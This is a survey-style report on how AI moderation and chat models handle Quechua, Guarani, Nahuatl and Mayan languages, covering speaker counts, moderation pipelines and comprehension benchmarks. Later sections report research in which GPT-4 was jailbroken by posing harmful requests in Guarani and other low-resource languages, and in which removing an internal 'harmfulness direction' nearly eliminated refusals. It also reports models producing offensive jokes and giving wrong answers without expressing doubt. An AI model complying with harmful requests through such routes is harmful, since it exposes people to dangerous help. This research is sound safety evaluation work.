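# Safety and moderation performance of AI systems in Indigenous languages of the Americas

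## The languages and the systems meant to protect their speakers

Social media platforms and AI companies use software to find threats, insults and other harmful text, and to keep chat models (large language models trained to converse and follow instructions) from helping with dangerous requests. Engineers have built and tested most of this software in English and a few other widely used languages, including Spanish. The same software handles messages from millions of people in the Americas who write in Quechua, Guarani, Nahuatl or one of the Mayan languages, often mixed with Spanish.

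Researchers class all of these languages as low-resource, regardless of how many people speak them, because little digital text or labelled data exists for training AI systems in them. The software can fail their speakers by leaving an abusive post in place (under-protection) or by taking down or restricting a harmless one (over-removal).

### Speakers and varieties

Quechua has more speakers than any other Indigenous language family in the Americas, but the exact number is unknown. *Indigenous Languages Spoken in Argentina* (Ticona, Carranza and Cotik, 2025) estimates over 6 million across Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, puts the number at around 10 million. Poor counting explains part of the gap. Ecuador's 2001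 census found about 500,000 speakers when most linguists estimated more than 2 million, and some of the higher totals rest on decades-old figures. Quechua has official status in Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador.

The numbers for Peru are better, but easy to misread. The linguist Luis Andrade Ciudad reports in *Noticias sobre lenguas indígenas en el último censo peruano* that 3,805,531 people, or 13.6% of the population, gave Quechua as their first language in the 2017 census, up from 3,363,578 ten years earlier. In the 2025 census, 17.2% of the people counted identified as Quechua, and 11.5% of those aged three and over had learned two languages in childhood, according to *Censos Nacionales de Población y Vivienda 2025* (2026), a presentation of the results by INEI, the national statistics institute. Neither figure is a count of Quechua speakers, since many people who identify as Quechua grew up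 speaking only Spanish. Mesa de Concertación (2025), a forum of Peruvian state bodies and civil society groups, warned that other people were sometimes answering the ethnicity question for the person counted. It urged INEI to make sure that census takers asked both that question and the one on mother tongue correctly.

Quechua is a language family, slightly less diverse than the Romance languages. Central Quechua is spoken in the highlands of central Peru, Southern Quechua from Ayacucho and Cusco down into Bolivia and northern Argentina, and Kichwa (or Quichua) mainly in Ecuador and parts of the Amazon. Neighbours within one region mostly understand each other, but a speaker from Ancash, in the centre, and one from Cusco, in the south, cannot converse effectively. So a company's statement that its product "supports Quechua" means little unless it names the variety. The Quechua text and speech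 collections that Ticona and colleagues found cover only the Cusco-Bolivian varieties. For the Quichua of Santiago del Estero, in Argentina, they found only one resource, a 2010 program that analyses word structure.

Guarani, by contrast, is a majority language in Paraguay and shares official status with Spanish. In a 2024 household survey reported in The Asunción Times' *Languages Spoken In Paraguay*, 38.7% of people aged five or older spoke both Guarani and Spanish at home, 30% spoke mainly Guarani and 28.5% mainly Spanish. Nearly four million of the country's roughly six million people therefore use Guarani at home. Other varieties are spoken in Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil. The Guarani of Argentina's Corrientes province differs from Paraguayan Guarani in its pronunciation, its share of Spanish loanwords and the word that marks a question.

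Argentina's 2022 census also shows how a count can miss speakers. According to Ticona and colleagues, census takers asked about language only if a person had first identified as a member of an Indigenous people. They then asked whether the person spoke that people's language, but did not record which language it was. A Paraguayan immigrant in Buenos Aires who speaks Guarani every day but does not consider herself Indigenous would not be counted as a speaker.

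Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, has about 1.65 million speakers according to Mexico's 2020 census, most of them in the centre and east of the country. Like Quechua, it has many varieties. Mexico's institute for Indigenous languages lists 30, and speakers of distant ones may struggle to understand each other. The Mayan languages are a family of about 30, including K'iche', Q'eqchi' and Mam in Guatemala and Yucatec Maya, Tseltal and Tsotsil in Mexico. Together they have roughly six million speakers, a small number of them in Belize. Mexican and Guatemalan law recognises Indigenous languages as national languages, but government, schooling and most online writing in both countries are in Spanish.

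### What makes these languages hard for software

In all of these languages, a single word can express what takes several words in Spanish or English. The Southern Quechua word *wasiykunapi*, "in my houses", combines *wasi* (house), *-y* (my), *-kuna* (plural) and *-pi* (in). Quechua has seven possessive endings, an optional plural and about ten endings that act like prepositions, so one noun has well over a hundred forms even before other suffixes are added. A program that compares whole words against a list will miss nearly all of these forms unless the list includes them. Language models split words into pieces instead, but developers derive those pieces from letter sequences that are common in the training text. When that text is mostly English and Spanish, the models tend to split Quechua words in places that make no sense in Quechua.

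Guarani builds words with prefixes as well as suffixes, and speakers readily attach both to Spanish roots. *Overview of GUA-SPA at IberLEF 2023* (Chiruzzo, Agüero-Torales and colleagues, 2023), which describes a competition on mixed Guarani and Spanish text, gives the example *osuspendeta*, "he or she will suspend", a word found in neither Spanish dictionaries nor traditional Guarani ones. The *o-* marks the third person, *suspende* comes from the Spanish verb *suspender*, and *-ta* marks the future.

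Code-switching is the mixing of two languages within a conversation, a sentence or a single word. Paraguayans call their everyday mixture of Guarani and Spanish Jopara. A tweet in the competition's data opens with two Guarani words, *che kuerai* ("I'm fed up"), and goes on in Spanish about paying 6,000 guaranis for a forty-second phone call. A reader who doesn't know Guarani would learn the price of the call but could miss that the writer is fed up. Other sentences use Guarani grammar throughout with Spanish nouns, as in *salud-pe*, the Spanish word for health with a Guarani ending. Quechua speakers also mix in Spanish, and Quechua has absorbed hundreds of Spanish words, such as *iskwila* from *escuela* (school).

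Spelling also varies within these languages. Some Quechua writers use three vowels and others five, so the city of Cusco can be *Qusqu* or *Qosqo*. Spellings differ between varieties too, and "sweet" is *mishki* in Ancash, *miski* in Ayacucho and *misk'i* in Cusco. Nahuatl writers choose between a spelling with colonial roots (*calli*, "house") and a modern one (*kali*). Standard Guarani puts a tilde on nasal vowels, but not every keyboard offers these letters, and the competition's own examples have *peteî* ("one") with a circumflex instead of the standard *peteĩ*. A person hardly notices the difference, but a computer treats the two letters as different characters and therefore the two spellings as different words.

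Ticona and colleagues observe that most Indigenous people use their languages mainly in speech, while most computational work on these languages borrows techniques made for written ones. People who never studied how to spell their language in school write it by ear, which adds more spelling variants. Much of what speakers share online is probably voice and video, which another program must transcribe before a text filter can check it.

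### The chain of safety systems

Content moderation is the set of rules, software and human review by which a social media platform decides what users may post. It typically starts with language identification, in which a program guesses the language of a post. That guess determines which tools and people handle the post next. A keyword filter may then check the post against a list of forbidden words. A classifier, a program that assigns text to categories such as abusive or not abusive, gives the post a score, and a high score can lead to removal or to review by a human moderator. Moderators may also review posts that other users report. Elswah and colleagues report that platforms employ thousands of moderators, often through outsourcing companies. In their four case studies, of Quechua, Tamil, Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic, they found that moderators generally had to review dialects other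 than their own, which led to many errors.

A guard model, which is a separate classifier, may check a request before the chat model processes it and check the answer before the user sees it. The chat model itself is also trained to refuse harmful requests, but it must understand a request to refuse it. If it mistakes a Guarani question about poison for one about cooking and replies with a recipe, it has neither refused nor complied, and the result is a comprehension failure.

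Not every product has all of these parts, and the order varies. Outsiders often cannot find out which parts a platform applies to a given language. Elswah and colleagues complain that companies keep most of their moderation practices closed to public scrutiny.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier checks 100 comments, 10 of which are abusive. It flags 8, of which 6 are abusive and 2 are harmless. The 2 harmless comments are false positives, and if the platform deletes them, that is over-removal. The 4 abusive comments the classifier missed are false negatives, and they stay up.

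Precision is the share of flagged comments that deserved the flag: 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of abusive comments that the classifier caught: 6 out of 10, or 60%. F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

Accuracy, the share of all 100 comments that the classifier judged correctly, is much less informative. Here it is 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90% while missing every comment that should be flagged.

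An average F1 score can obscure a similar problem. In the Guarani-Spanish competition, teams had to label every word in a set of news sentences and tweets as Guarani, Spanish, mixed, part of a name, foreign or other. Chiruzzo and colleagues report a best score of 0.938, from a team at Indiana University, against 0.733 for a simple method that gave each word its most frequent label in the training data. These scores weight each category by its size. Only 47 of the 2,857 test items were mixed words like *osuspendeta*, so a system could get them all wrong with little effect on its score. Mixed words were among the hardest to label. Only 3 of the 47 were labelled correctly by all three teams, and one of those 3 had appeared in the training data. A team from Helsinki, which wrote special rules for Guarani affixes, had the best precision on mixed words, while the Indiana team had better recall.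 This weakness matters for moderation because an insult with a Spanish root and Guarani endings is a mixed word.

### How a first mistake spreads

In a hypothetical case, a comment in Jopara insults a neighbour with a Spanish swear word inside a Guarani verb. The language identifier finds several Spanish words and labels the whole comment Spanish. The Spanish keyword list contains only the Spanish forms of the swear word, so the filter finds no match. The Spanish classifier, which was not trained on Guarani affixes, gives the comment a low score, so it is not sent to a moderator. When the neighbour reports the comment, its Spanish label sends the report to the Spanish queue, where a moderator in another country who cannot read Guarani closes the case.

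In a hypothetical example, a language identifier sends 80 of 100 abusive Guarani comments to a classifier trained on Guarani and the other 20 to a Spanish classifier. The Guarani classifier catches 70% of the comments it receives, or 56, and the Spanish classifier catches 4, for a total of 60. Even a perfect Guarani classifier would raise the total only to 84, because the Spanish classifier would still miss 16 of the comments sent to it. The Spanish filter can also wrongly flag a harmless Quechua word that looks like a Spanish insult.

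Language identification errors also affect chat models that do not run an identifier on users' messages, because developers commonly use identifiers to sort web pages when they assemble training text. Mislabeled Guarani pages drop out of the Guarani data, and pages in other languages end up in it. A model trained on this data has a poorer grasp of Guarani, which affects everything it does in the language, including its refusals.

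### Three shortages of data

People often attribute all these weaknesses to "lack of data," a phrase that covers three shortages with different effects and remedies.

Models first learn a language from raw text, meaning ordinary sentences, and some Indigenous languages of the Americas have much more of it than others. Paraguayan Guarani has a comparatively large amount. Ticona and colleagues list several collections of Guarani text and one of Guarani sentences paired with Spanish translations, which they describe as the first medium-sized collection for its whole language family. They found much less for most other languages in their survey. Collections also exist for Nahuatl and the Mayan languages, but their sizes vary widely. More text helps a model process a language, but it does not show the model which sentences are threats.

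Training or testing a moderation system takes real comments that people who know the language have labelled as abusive or harmless, and these are expensive to produce. For the 1,500 short texts of the Guarani-Spanish competition, the organisers found six annotators fluent in Spanish with "some knowledge of Guarani". Only the three who knew Guarani best worked on the hardest task, deciding how each stretch of Spanish fitted into its sentence. On a shared sample, the average F1 between their answers was just 0.76. Those labels concern language and names, not abuse. Judging whether a remark is an insult, a joke between friends or a quotation is at least as hard, and annotators have to read a lot of abuse to do it.

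Engineers try to get around both shortages with cross-lingual transfer, which means training a system in some languages, usually English or Spanish, and relying on it to work in others. This sometimes works, but checking whether it has requires test sets written by speakers, which are also missing. A test translated from English covers the insults and dangers its English-speaking writers thought of, in tidy sentences with standard spelling. It is unlikely to include a slur against people from the highlands, the way a teenager in Cusco types, or Jopara. In Argentina, linguists have described some local varieties so little that Ticona and colleagues find it hard to judge how well tools made in other countries would work there.

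## How well chat models understand Indigenous languages

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well chat models understand Quechua, Guarani, Nahuatl and other Indigenous languages of the Americas. Their tests differ so much that Quechua ranks near the top in one study and at the bottom in another.

### Reading a language and writing it

Understanding a language and writing it are separate abilities. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) measures them with separate vocabulary tests, the simplest of which covers more than 2,700 languages. Models translate words into English to test understanding, and from English to test writing, which the paper calls generation. A model that correctly translates the Malay word *ujan* as "rain" may still fail to produce *ujan* when asked for the Malay word for rain. Scoring is a little stricter for writing because Chang and Bafna accept English synonyms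 but have no synonym lists for the other languages.

Writing a language is usually harder than reading it. A reader who recognises *wasi* (house) in the Quechua word *wasiykunapi* can often guess the rest from context, while a writer has to know every ending and put them in the right order. A model that answers a Quechua question in Spanish only has to read Quechua. But a model can also learn a language's common words and endings and string them into plausible sentences that have little to do with the question.

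### Recognising the language

In *Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas*, Vasselli, Martínez Peguero and colleagues (2026) at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan tested models on reading only. They covered 13 languages, including Guarani, Nahuatl and the Ayacucho variety of Southern Quechua, but no Mayan language. The published results cover eight models from five families. Three are large models that the researchers used over the internet (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), and five are smaller models that anyone can download (three versions of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3).

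The simplest task was to name the language of a sentence, with 459 sentences per language. When the wrong options were languages like English, French and German, every model scored between 94% and 100%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the wrong options were other Indigenous languages, GPT-4.1 dropped to 81% and the smallest Qwen model to 41%. When the options were all 13 languages and Spanish, guessing would give 7%, and the best model, Gemini, reached 65%. With no options given, Gemini again did best, at 48%.

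Accuracy varied sharply between the languages included in these averages. When given no list of languages to choose from, the three large models named Guarani, Nahuatl and Quechua correctly at least 97% of the time, but Bribri (Costa Rica), Chatino and Otomí (both Mexico) at most 1% of the time. The smaller models all scored at least 72% on Nahuatl but did much worse on Guarani. The larger Llama model recognised 79% of the Guarani sentences, the middle Qwen model 7% and the smallest Qwen model 2%.

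When given the full list of languages, GPT-4.1 mistook at most 2% of the sentences in any other language for Quechua, Guarani or Nahuatl. It therefore did not inflate its score for Quechua by giving that answer whenever it saw an unfamiliar language. Vasselli and colleagues publish no such breakdown for the smaller models, so those models' good scores for Quechua and Nahuatl are less certain.

The models best recognised the five Indigenous languages that have their own Wikipedia, which range from Quechua, with about 24,000 articles, to Wayuunaiki (Colombia and Venezuela), with 695. Wikipedia pages include the name or code of their language, so models may learn from them to connect the name with the text. Vasselli and colleagues point out that having a Wikipedia may also just be a sign that a language has more text online.

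A model can recognise a language while knowing very little of it. GPT-4.1's score for recognising Bribri rose from 9% to 72% when the prompt included four example sentences in each language. Four sentences are too few to learn Bribri from, so the model must have been matching letters and word shapes.

### Using what a sentence means

In the most informative of their tests, a model fills a gap in a Spanish sentence. *Cuenta con 20 ___ por día* ("It has 20 ___ a day") could be about calories, books, volunteers or dollars. The model answers once with only the Spanish sentence and once with a Guarani version beside it, which is about 20 people who work without pay. A model that understands the Guarani will choose "volunteers". The score, or gain, is the accuracy with the translation minus the accuracy without it. The researchers first removed every sentence that a small model, GPT-4o-mini, could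 complete from the Spanish alone. The test includes more than 400 sentences for each of the three languages in the table below.

A third task covers only Bribri and Nahuatl. The model reads a sentence and identifies a grammatical feature, such as the verb's tense or person.

| Test (GPT-4.1 / Gemini 2.0 Flash / DeepSeek-V3) | Chance | Guarani | Nahuatl | Ayacucho Quechua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the language, no list | 0% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 99 / 99 / 99% | 97 / 100 / 100% |
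| Gain from the translation, in percentage points | 0 | 40 / 42 / 23 | 26 / 39 / 29 | 34 / 45 / 36 |
| Grammatical features | 27% | not tested | 55 / 66 / 60% | not tested |

The gains are too large for chance to plausibly explain, so the three models clearly got meaning from the Guarani, Nahuatl and Quechua sentences. Vasselli and colleagues don't report the accuracies behind the gains, which makes it harder to tell how much the models missed. If a model began at the 25% expected from guessing, a gain of 42 points would bring it to 67%, which still leaves a third of the sentences wrong. The test conditions were also easy, because the models had a Spanish version of each sentence and only had to find one word.

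A model can reliably recognize Wayuunaiki yet show little sign of understanding it. GPT-4.1 identified the language correctly 92% of the time but gained nothing from the Wayuunaiki translations, while Gemini identified it 97% of the time and gained 9 points. A company that tests only whether its model can identify a user's language could therefore overestimate how well the model understands Wayuunaiki.

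On a 1,949-item test of Nahuatl grammar, the small models scored between 25% and 31%, about the same as guessing. The large models did much better but still got at least a third of the items wrong. Some items test whether a model can tell if a sentence is negated, which matters a great deal in a medical instruction. The published scores do not separate these items from the rest.

### Whole articles and newer models

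GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all date from 2025, and the smaller models are older. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, August 2026) tested a later generation: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The study gave these models whole articles, rather than single sentences, in 18 languages, including Guarani and Ayacucho Quechua. The questions and answers were always in English. Only the language of the article changed, so a lower score suggests that the model had trouble reading that language.

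The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, which has human translations into many languages that other publishers ignore. The main results are based on 150 articles and on questions that require some inference. Da Silva and Eicher scored each answer by comparing its words with those of a reference answer, using F1. If the model's answer has eight words, the reference has ten and they share four, precision is 0.5 (4/8), recall is 0.4 (4/10) and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.44. Correct answers worded differently from the reference lose points, so even good answers score well below 1.

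The models averaged 0.456 with the English articles and 0.395 with the Portuguese ones. With the Ayacucho Quechua articles they scored 0.059 lower than with the Portuguese ones, or about 0.336. That is 26% below English, the largest loss among the 16 languages the study compared with English and Portuguese. Da Silva and Eicher give the exact figure for Guarani only in a chart, but the averages in their text imply a loss of about 0.08 to 0.10 relative to English, or roughly a fifth. The models did worse with Guarani than with Malagasy, Nepali and Samoan, which have similarly few digital resources.

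A smaller experiment suggests that the models understood far less than three quarters of the Quechua, the share that a 26% loss might imply. Da Silva and Eicher asked 36 of the questions without giving any article, and the models still averaged 0.285 from general knowledge and guesswork. Adding the English article raised the score by 0.147, the Portuguese one by 0.087 and the Quechua one by only 0.016. The experiment covered only four of the five models and had no margins of error, so the exact figure could easily change with more questions. Results on a second set of texts also suggest that the models understand Quechua poorly. On FLORES-200, a widely used collection of translated text, three of the models lost 0.238 on Ayacucho Quechua, compared with an average of 0.136 for the 16 languages.

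Vasselli and colleagues tested the same variety of Quechua and found some of their largest gains there. The comparison groups explain much of the difference in results. Vasselli and colleagues compared Quechua with other Indigenous languages of Latin America, several with fewer than 100,000 speakers and most with far less text online. Da Silva and Eicher compared it mainly with languages that have much more text online, such as Swahili, Icelandic and Georgian. The tasks also differed, since picking one of four Spanish words takes less understanding than following an argument through a whole article.

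Averaged over the 16 languages, scores dropped least from English for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash (0.062 and 0.063) and most for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.101), which had the highest English score. The published text does not give each model's figures for Quechua or Guarani. Developers have released stronger models since, so results from 2025 in particular may understate what current models can do.

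### Answers written in the language

Unlike these two studies, Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues (2025) asked models to write sentences in Indigenous languages for *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank. The researchers work for LLYC, a consulting firm, and Microsoft sponsored the project. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3, all from 2024. The seven languages included K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, and Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche in Chile and Argentina.

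Each model had to write an article and an email and summarise a document, doing each task once from a short request and once from a detailed one. The answers were scored from 0 to 10 for expression (grammar, fluency, coherence), understanding (whether the model did what the request asked) and cultural fit. Spanish counts as 10 by definition. Basque served as a comparison because it has about as many speakers as some of the Indigenous languages, though it has far more web pages and Wikipedia articles than any of them.

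| Language | Expression | Understanding | Answered in Spanish | Answered in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 4.53 | 4.48 | 13% | 17% |
| Nahuatl | 3.70 | 3.77 | 20% | 20% |
| Aymara | 3.08 | 2.48 | 27% | 7% |
| Guarani | 2.68 | 2.88 | 37% | 10% |
| K'iche' | 0.42 | 0.43 | 13% | 23% |
| Mapudungun | no score | no score | 10% | 30% |
| Basque | 7.58 | 6.03 | 0% | 13% |

The most common error was answering in the wrong language, which happened in 35% of cases across the Indigenous languages. In another 11%, the models mixed languages or kept repeating the same phrase. Lucas and colleagues call the remaining 54% "apparently correct", which seems to mean only that the answer was in the right language and free of such obvious faults. In Nahuatl, K'iche' and Mapudungun, the models translated the request instead of carrying it out about one time in ten. In longer conversations, they confused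 "I" and "you". Their answers were also only about 28% as long as the Spanish ones.

The models that users cannot download did much better than Llama 3 and Phi-3 at understanding Nahuatl, averaging 5.39 compared with 1.33. Both groups failed in K'iche', where they averaged 0.64 and 0.13 respectively.

These numbers need more caution than those of the other two studies because they seem to rest on few answers. Five models, three tasks and two levels of detail make 30 answers per language, which fits the percentages in the table. The 37% for Guarani would then be 11 answers. Lucas and colleagues report that 44% of the wrong answers in Guarani and 20% of those in Quechua became correct after a more detailed request. By the same arithmetic, that is four answers in Guarani and one in Quechua.

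The requests may have been faulty. Lucas and colleagues produced them with machine translation or, where that wasn't available, with the chat model that seemed to translate best. They found no automatic translator for K'iche', so a chat model presumably produced the K'iche' requests, and translation errors may account for some of the low score. The Quechua requests contained many office terms built on Spanish roots, such as *inversionistakunapaq* ("for investors"), which could have nudged the models towards Spanish.

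It is also unclear who scored the answers. The report thanks seven interpreters of Nahuatl, Aymara, Mapudungun, Quechua and Guarani and calls their help essential to the evaluation, but it names no interpreter of K'iche'. Its description of the method does not explain how the interpreters scored the answers or whether two people ever scored the same one. For further tests, including ones on humour, bias and document descriptions, the team machine-translated the answers back into Spanish and judged the translations. This was possible only for languages with a machine translator, such as Quechua and Guarani.

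The marks for expression and understanding are almost identical in most rows, as one would expect if the two were hard to tell apart. A model that understood a Guarani request perfectly but wrote poor Guarani would probably lose points on both. The further tests separate the two abilities better, and they show that the models understood more than their writing suggested. When the request was in an Indigenous language but the product was an image or computer code, the models managed 60% to 70% of what they should have. When they had to describe or explain such material in the language, they had about 2.5 times as much difficulty.

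### Misuse and wrong advice

The better a model understands a language, the more it can help someone who asks for something harmful in that language. By 2025, the large models understood enough Guarani, Nahuatl and Quechua to act on simple requests. How often they refuse harmful requests must be measured separately. Poor writing offers little protection, because a model that cannot write good Guarani may answer in Spanish, which most Guarani speakers in Paraguay can read.

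When Lucas and colleagues asked for jokes or parody in Indigenous languages, they got the models to produce offensive material, including racist, sexist and homophobic remarks, 70% of the time. They report no comparable figure for Spanish, so the language may not be the cause.

A model can appear safe because it understands a language poorly. In the same study, K'iche' scored highest of the five scored Indigenous languages for avoiding offensive or inappropriate content, at 5.33, but lowest for understanding. Quechua, which the models understood best, scored 2.13 for avoiding such content. A model that produces little sensible K'iche' has few chances to offend anyone, and there may have been no K'iche' speaker to notice if it did. A safety test that counts only harmful answers would rate this as good behaviour, even though it mostly reflects a failure to understand the language.

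A model can seem to understand an Indigenous language when it does not. In Southern Quechua, a speaker uses *hampita upyanchu?* to ask whether someone is drinking their medicine and *mana hampita upyanchu* to say that they are not. Both phrases end in *-chu*, and the word *mana* distinguishes them. A model that recognises only "medicine" and "drink" could write a fluent reply about taking medicine and miss that the patient is not taking it.

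Models rarely warn the user that an answer may be wrong. In tests by Lucas and colleagues, a third of the answers to short requests in Quechua were wrong, as were about half of those in Nahuatl. No answer in either language apologized or expressed doubt. In Guarani, 60% of answers were wrong, and only about one in thirty expressed any doubt. Answers expressed doubt slightly more often in K'iche' and Mapudungun, which have the least text online.

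Many errors are also hard to spot. An incomplete summary of a medicine leaflet, for example, can read well but omit the maximum dose. Da Silva and Eicher had two other language models classify the mistakes in 2,000 pairs of answers, one based on an English article and the other on the same article in another language. They deliberately picked many pairs in which the second answer scored worse, and the sample covers all 16 languages, so the rates do not describe Quechua or Guarani in particular. One classifier found that 23% of the answers based on the other languages were incomplete, 7% added something the article did not support, and only 1.5% contained outright contradictions.

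None of the three studies tested medical advice. The nearest evidence on law comes from Lucas and colleagues, who found that models described documents about crafts and traditional culture with 50% more depth and detail than financial, technical, administrative or legal ones. They also found that models answering in an Indigenous language tended to explain natural phenomena through myths instead of science, twice as often in Quechua as in Guarani. When they asked in Quechua how the world was created, the answers referred to Pachamama, the earth mother, or to gods of the sun, rain and thunder. Such answers may suit questions about Andean beliefs, but people who ask in Quechua about an illness or a land title need the same facts as people who ask in Spanish.

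## Refusal of harmful requests in Guarani

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests mostly in English, so a model can learn some Guarani from websites without being trained on any refusals in Guarani. Only one known study, from 2023, has tested whether refusal carries over from English to an Indigenous language of the Americas.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Jailbreaking a model means getting it to do something that its safety training should prevent. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) gave the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 520 harmful requests in English and 12 other languages, including Guarani. They classified each answer by hand as compliance, refusal or unclear. They counted an answer as compliance if it encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one step towards it.

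In English, GPT-4 refused 515 of the requests and complied with 5. In Guarani, it refused 95, complied with 83 and gave unclear answers to the other 342. The table also includes the study's three other low-resource languages, none of which are from the Americas. The last column is calculated from the other columns.

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Complied, as a share of clear answers |
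|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0% | 1% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% | 47% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% | 76% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% | 86% |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of these four low-resource languages, not in Guarani alone. In Zulu, GPT-4 complied with 53% of requests.

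Some of the unclear answers were nonsense or repeated the same phrase. In others, GPT-4 explained a word from the request or took it in the wrong sense. It often responded to Guarani requests by only naming the language or translating the request into English. One reply, in Spanish, said only that the user's sentence was in Guarani, one of the most widely spoken Indigenous languages in Paraguay. Not all of these are comprehension failures, since a model that translates a request correctly has understood its words.

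OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so these figures are out of date. They are still useful because they show how much a safety score can depend on how unclear answers are counted.

### What the unclear answers hide

GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16% of the Guarani requests, which looks mild next to 53% in Zulu, but the many unclear answers keep that figure low. Among the clear answers in Guarani, the share that complied was:

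15.96 / (15.96 + 18.27) = 15.96 / 34.23 ≈ 0.47

When GPT-4 clearly complied or clearly refused in Guarani, it complied almost half the time. By this measure, its refusals were about as weak in Guarani as in Scots Gaelic. It gave nearly three times as many harmful answers in Scots Gaelic because far more of its answers in that language were clear.

If a later model understood all 520 Guarani requests and still complied with 47% of them, the number of harmful answers would rise from 83 to about 242, even though the model would be no less likely to refuse requests it understood.

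The 47% can also mislead. It is based on 178 answers, about a third of the total, and these are not a random sample. They came from the requests that GPT-4 could process most easily, perhaps because these were shorter or had more Spanish loanwords. If it had been able to process the other 342, it might have refused them more often or less often. The compliance rate would have stayed at 16% if it had refused them all and risen to 82% if it had complied with them all. Dropping the unclear answers can also produce absurd scores. A model that complied with one request and answered the other 519 with nonsense would have a compliance rate of 100%.

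Yong and colleagues counted GPT-4's replies that it did not understand the language as refusals, reasoning that they work as an implicit safety mechanism. But GPT-4 might give the same reply to a harmless question in Guarani. The paper does not report how many of the 95 refusals were of this kind. If 20 were, GPT-4 would have complied in 83 of the remaining 158 clear answers, or 53%.

Yong and colleagues did not study what caused the unclear answers. Faulty wording in the requests and GPT-4's poor Guarani are both possible causes. The researchers recommend further tests with requests that Guarani speakers have written themselves.

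GPT-4's safety score in Guarani depends heavily on how unclear answers are counted. Its 520 answers score 84% if unclear answers count as safe, 53% if they are left out and 18% if they count as failures.

### Failing to understand or failing to act

Weak refusal in a low-resource language has two main explanations. A model may process a request well enough to answer it but fail to detect what makes it harmful, or it may detect the harm internally and still not refuse. The answers can look identical, but the remedies differ. The first problem requires the model to learn the language better, while the second may require only an adjustment.

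*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation inside three small open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). The six low-resource languages among the 23 tested were all from Africa or Asia (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba). On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most web text, but only 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. The study did not separate compliance from nonsense in the other 56.1%, so some of those responses may not have been harmful.

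A language model turns each request into long lists of numbers, one list for each stage of processing. Aziz and colleagues took the numbers from one stage and averaged them over harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, then over harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, *v*, that points from harmless to harmful. If *h(x)* stands for the numbers of a request *x*, its harmfulness score is:

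s(x) = h(x) · v

Removing this direction from the models' processing reduced refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

The score also separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages than in languages such as English. Suppose a model tends to refuse requests that score above 10, and harmful requests average 14 in English but 8 in Swahili, where harmless ones average 2. The score would still separate harmful from harmless requests in Swahili, but the model would rarely refuse the harmful ones.

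To correct this, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on these internal numbers and adjusted it to each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. If the classifier labeled a request harmful, they added the harmfulness direction to the model's processing; otherwise, they removed it. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%.

The correction raised the models' average refusal rate for harmless requests from 9.8% to 12.7%. The increase was much larger in some languages. Qwen's rate rose from 11.6% to 25.6% in Sinhala and from 39.8% to 48.6% in Yoruba.

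After the researchers added the direction, the models still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests. The classifier had missed nearly all of these requests in Gemma, but it had correctly flagged about two thirds of them in Qwen, so a weak signal is only part of the problem.

A study of Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi casts more doubt on the idea that models recognise the harm. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal survives in another language. For each language they subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gives a difference *r*, and then calculated:

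share kept = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

Along the English direction, most combinations of model and language kept less than 10% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests measured in English, and several values were negative. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

The two findings are partly compatible, because even a small difference in scores can separate harmful requests from harmless ones if the scores vary little. The negative values, which mean that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, are harder to explain. Aziz and colleagues found good separation in two of the same languages, Amharic and Swahili, and in two of the same model families. Oppong and colleagues used different requests and took their direction from English alone instead of ten languages, which may explain the conflict.

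Neither study covered Guarani. The 342 unclear answers suggest that poor comprehension was GPT-4's larger problem in 2023. The 83 harmful answers show that it sometimes understood a request well enough to help, but they don't show whether it recognized the request as harmful. Outside researchers cannot check this because OpenAI does not give them access to GPT-4's internals.

### Scoring comprehension separately

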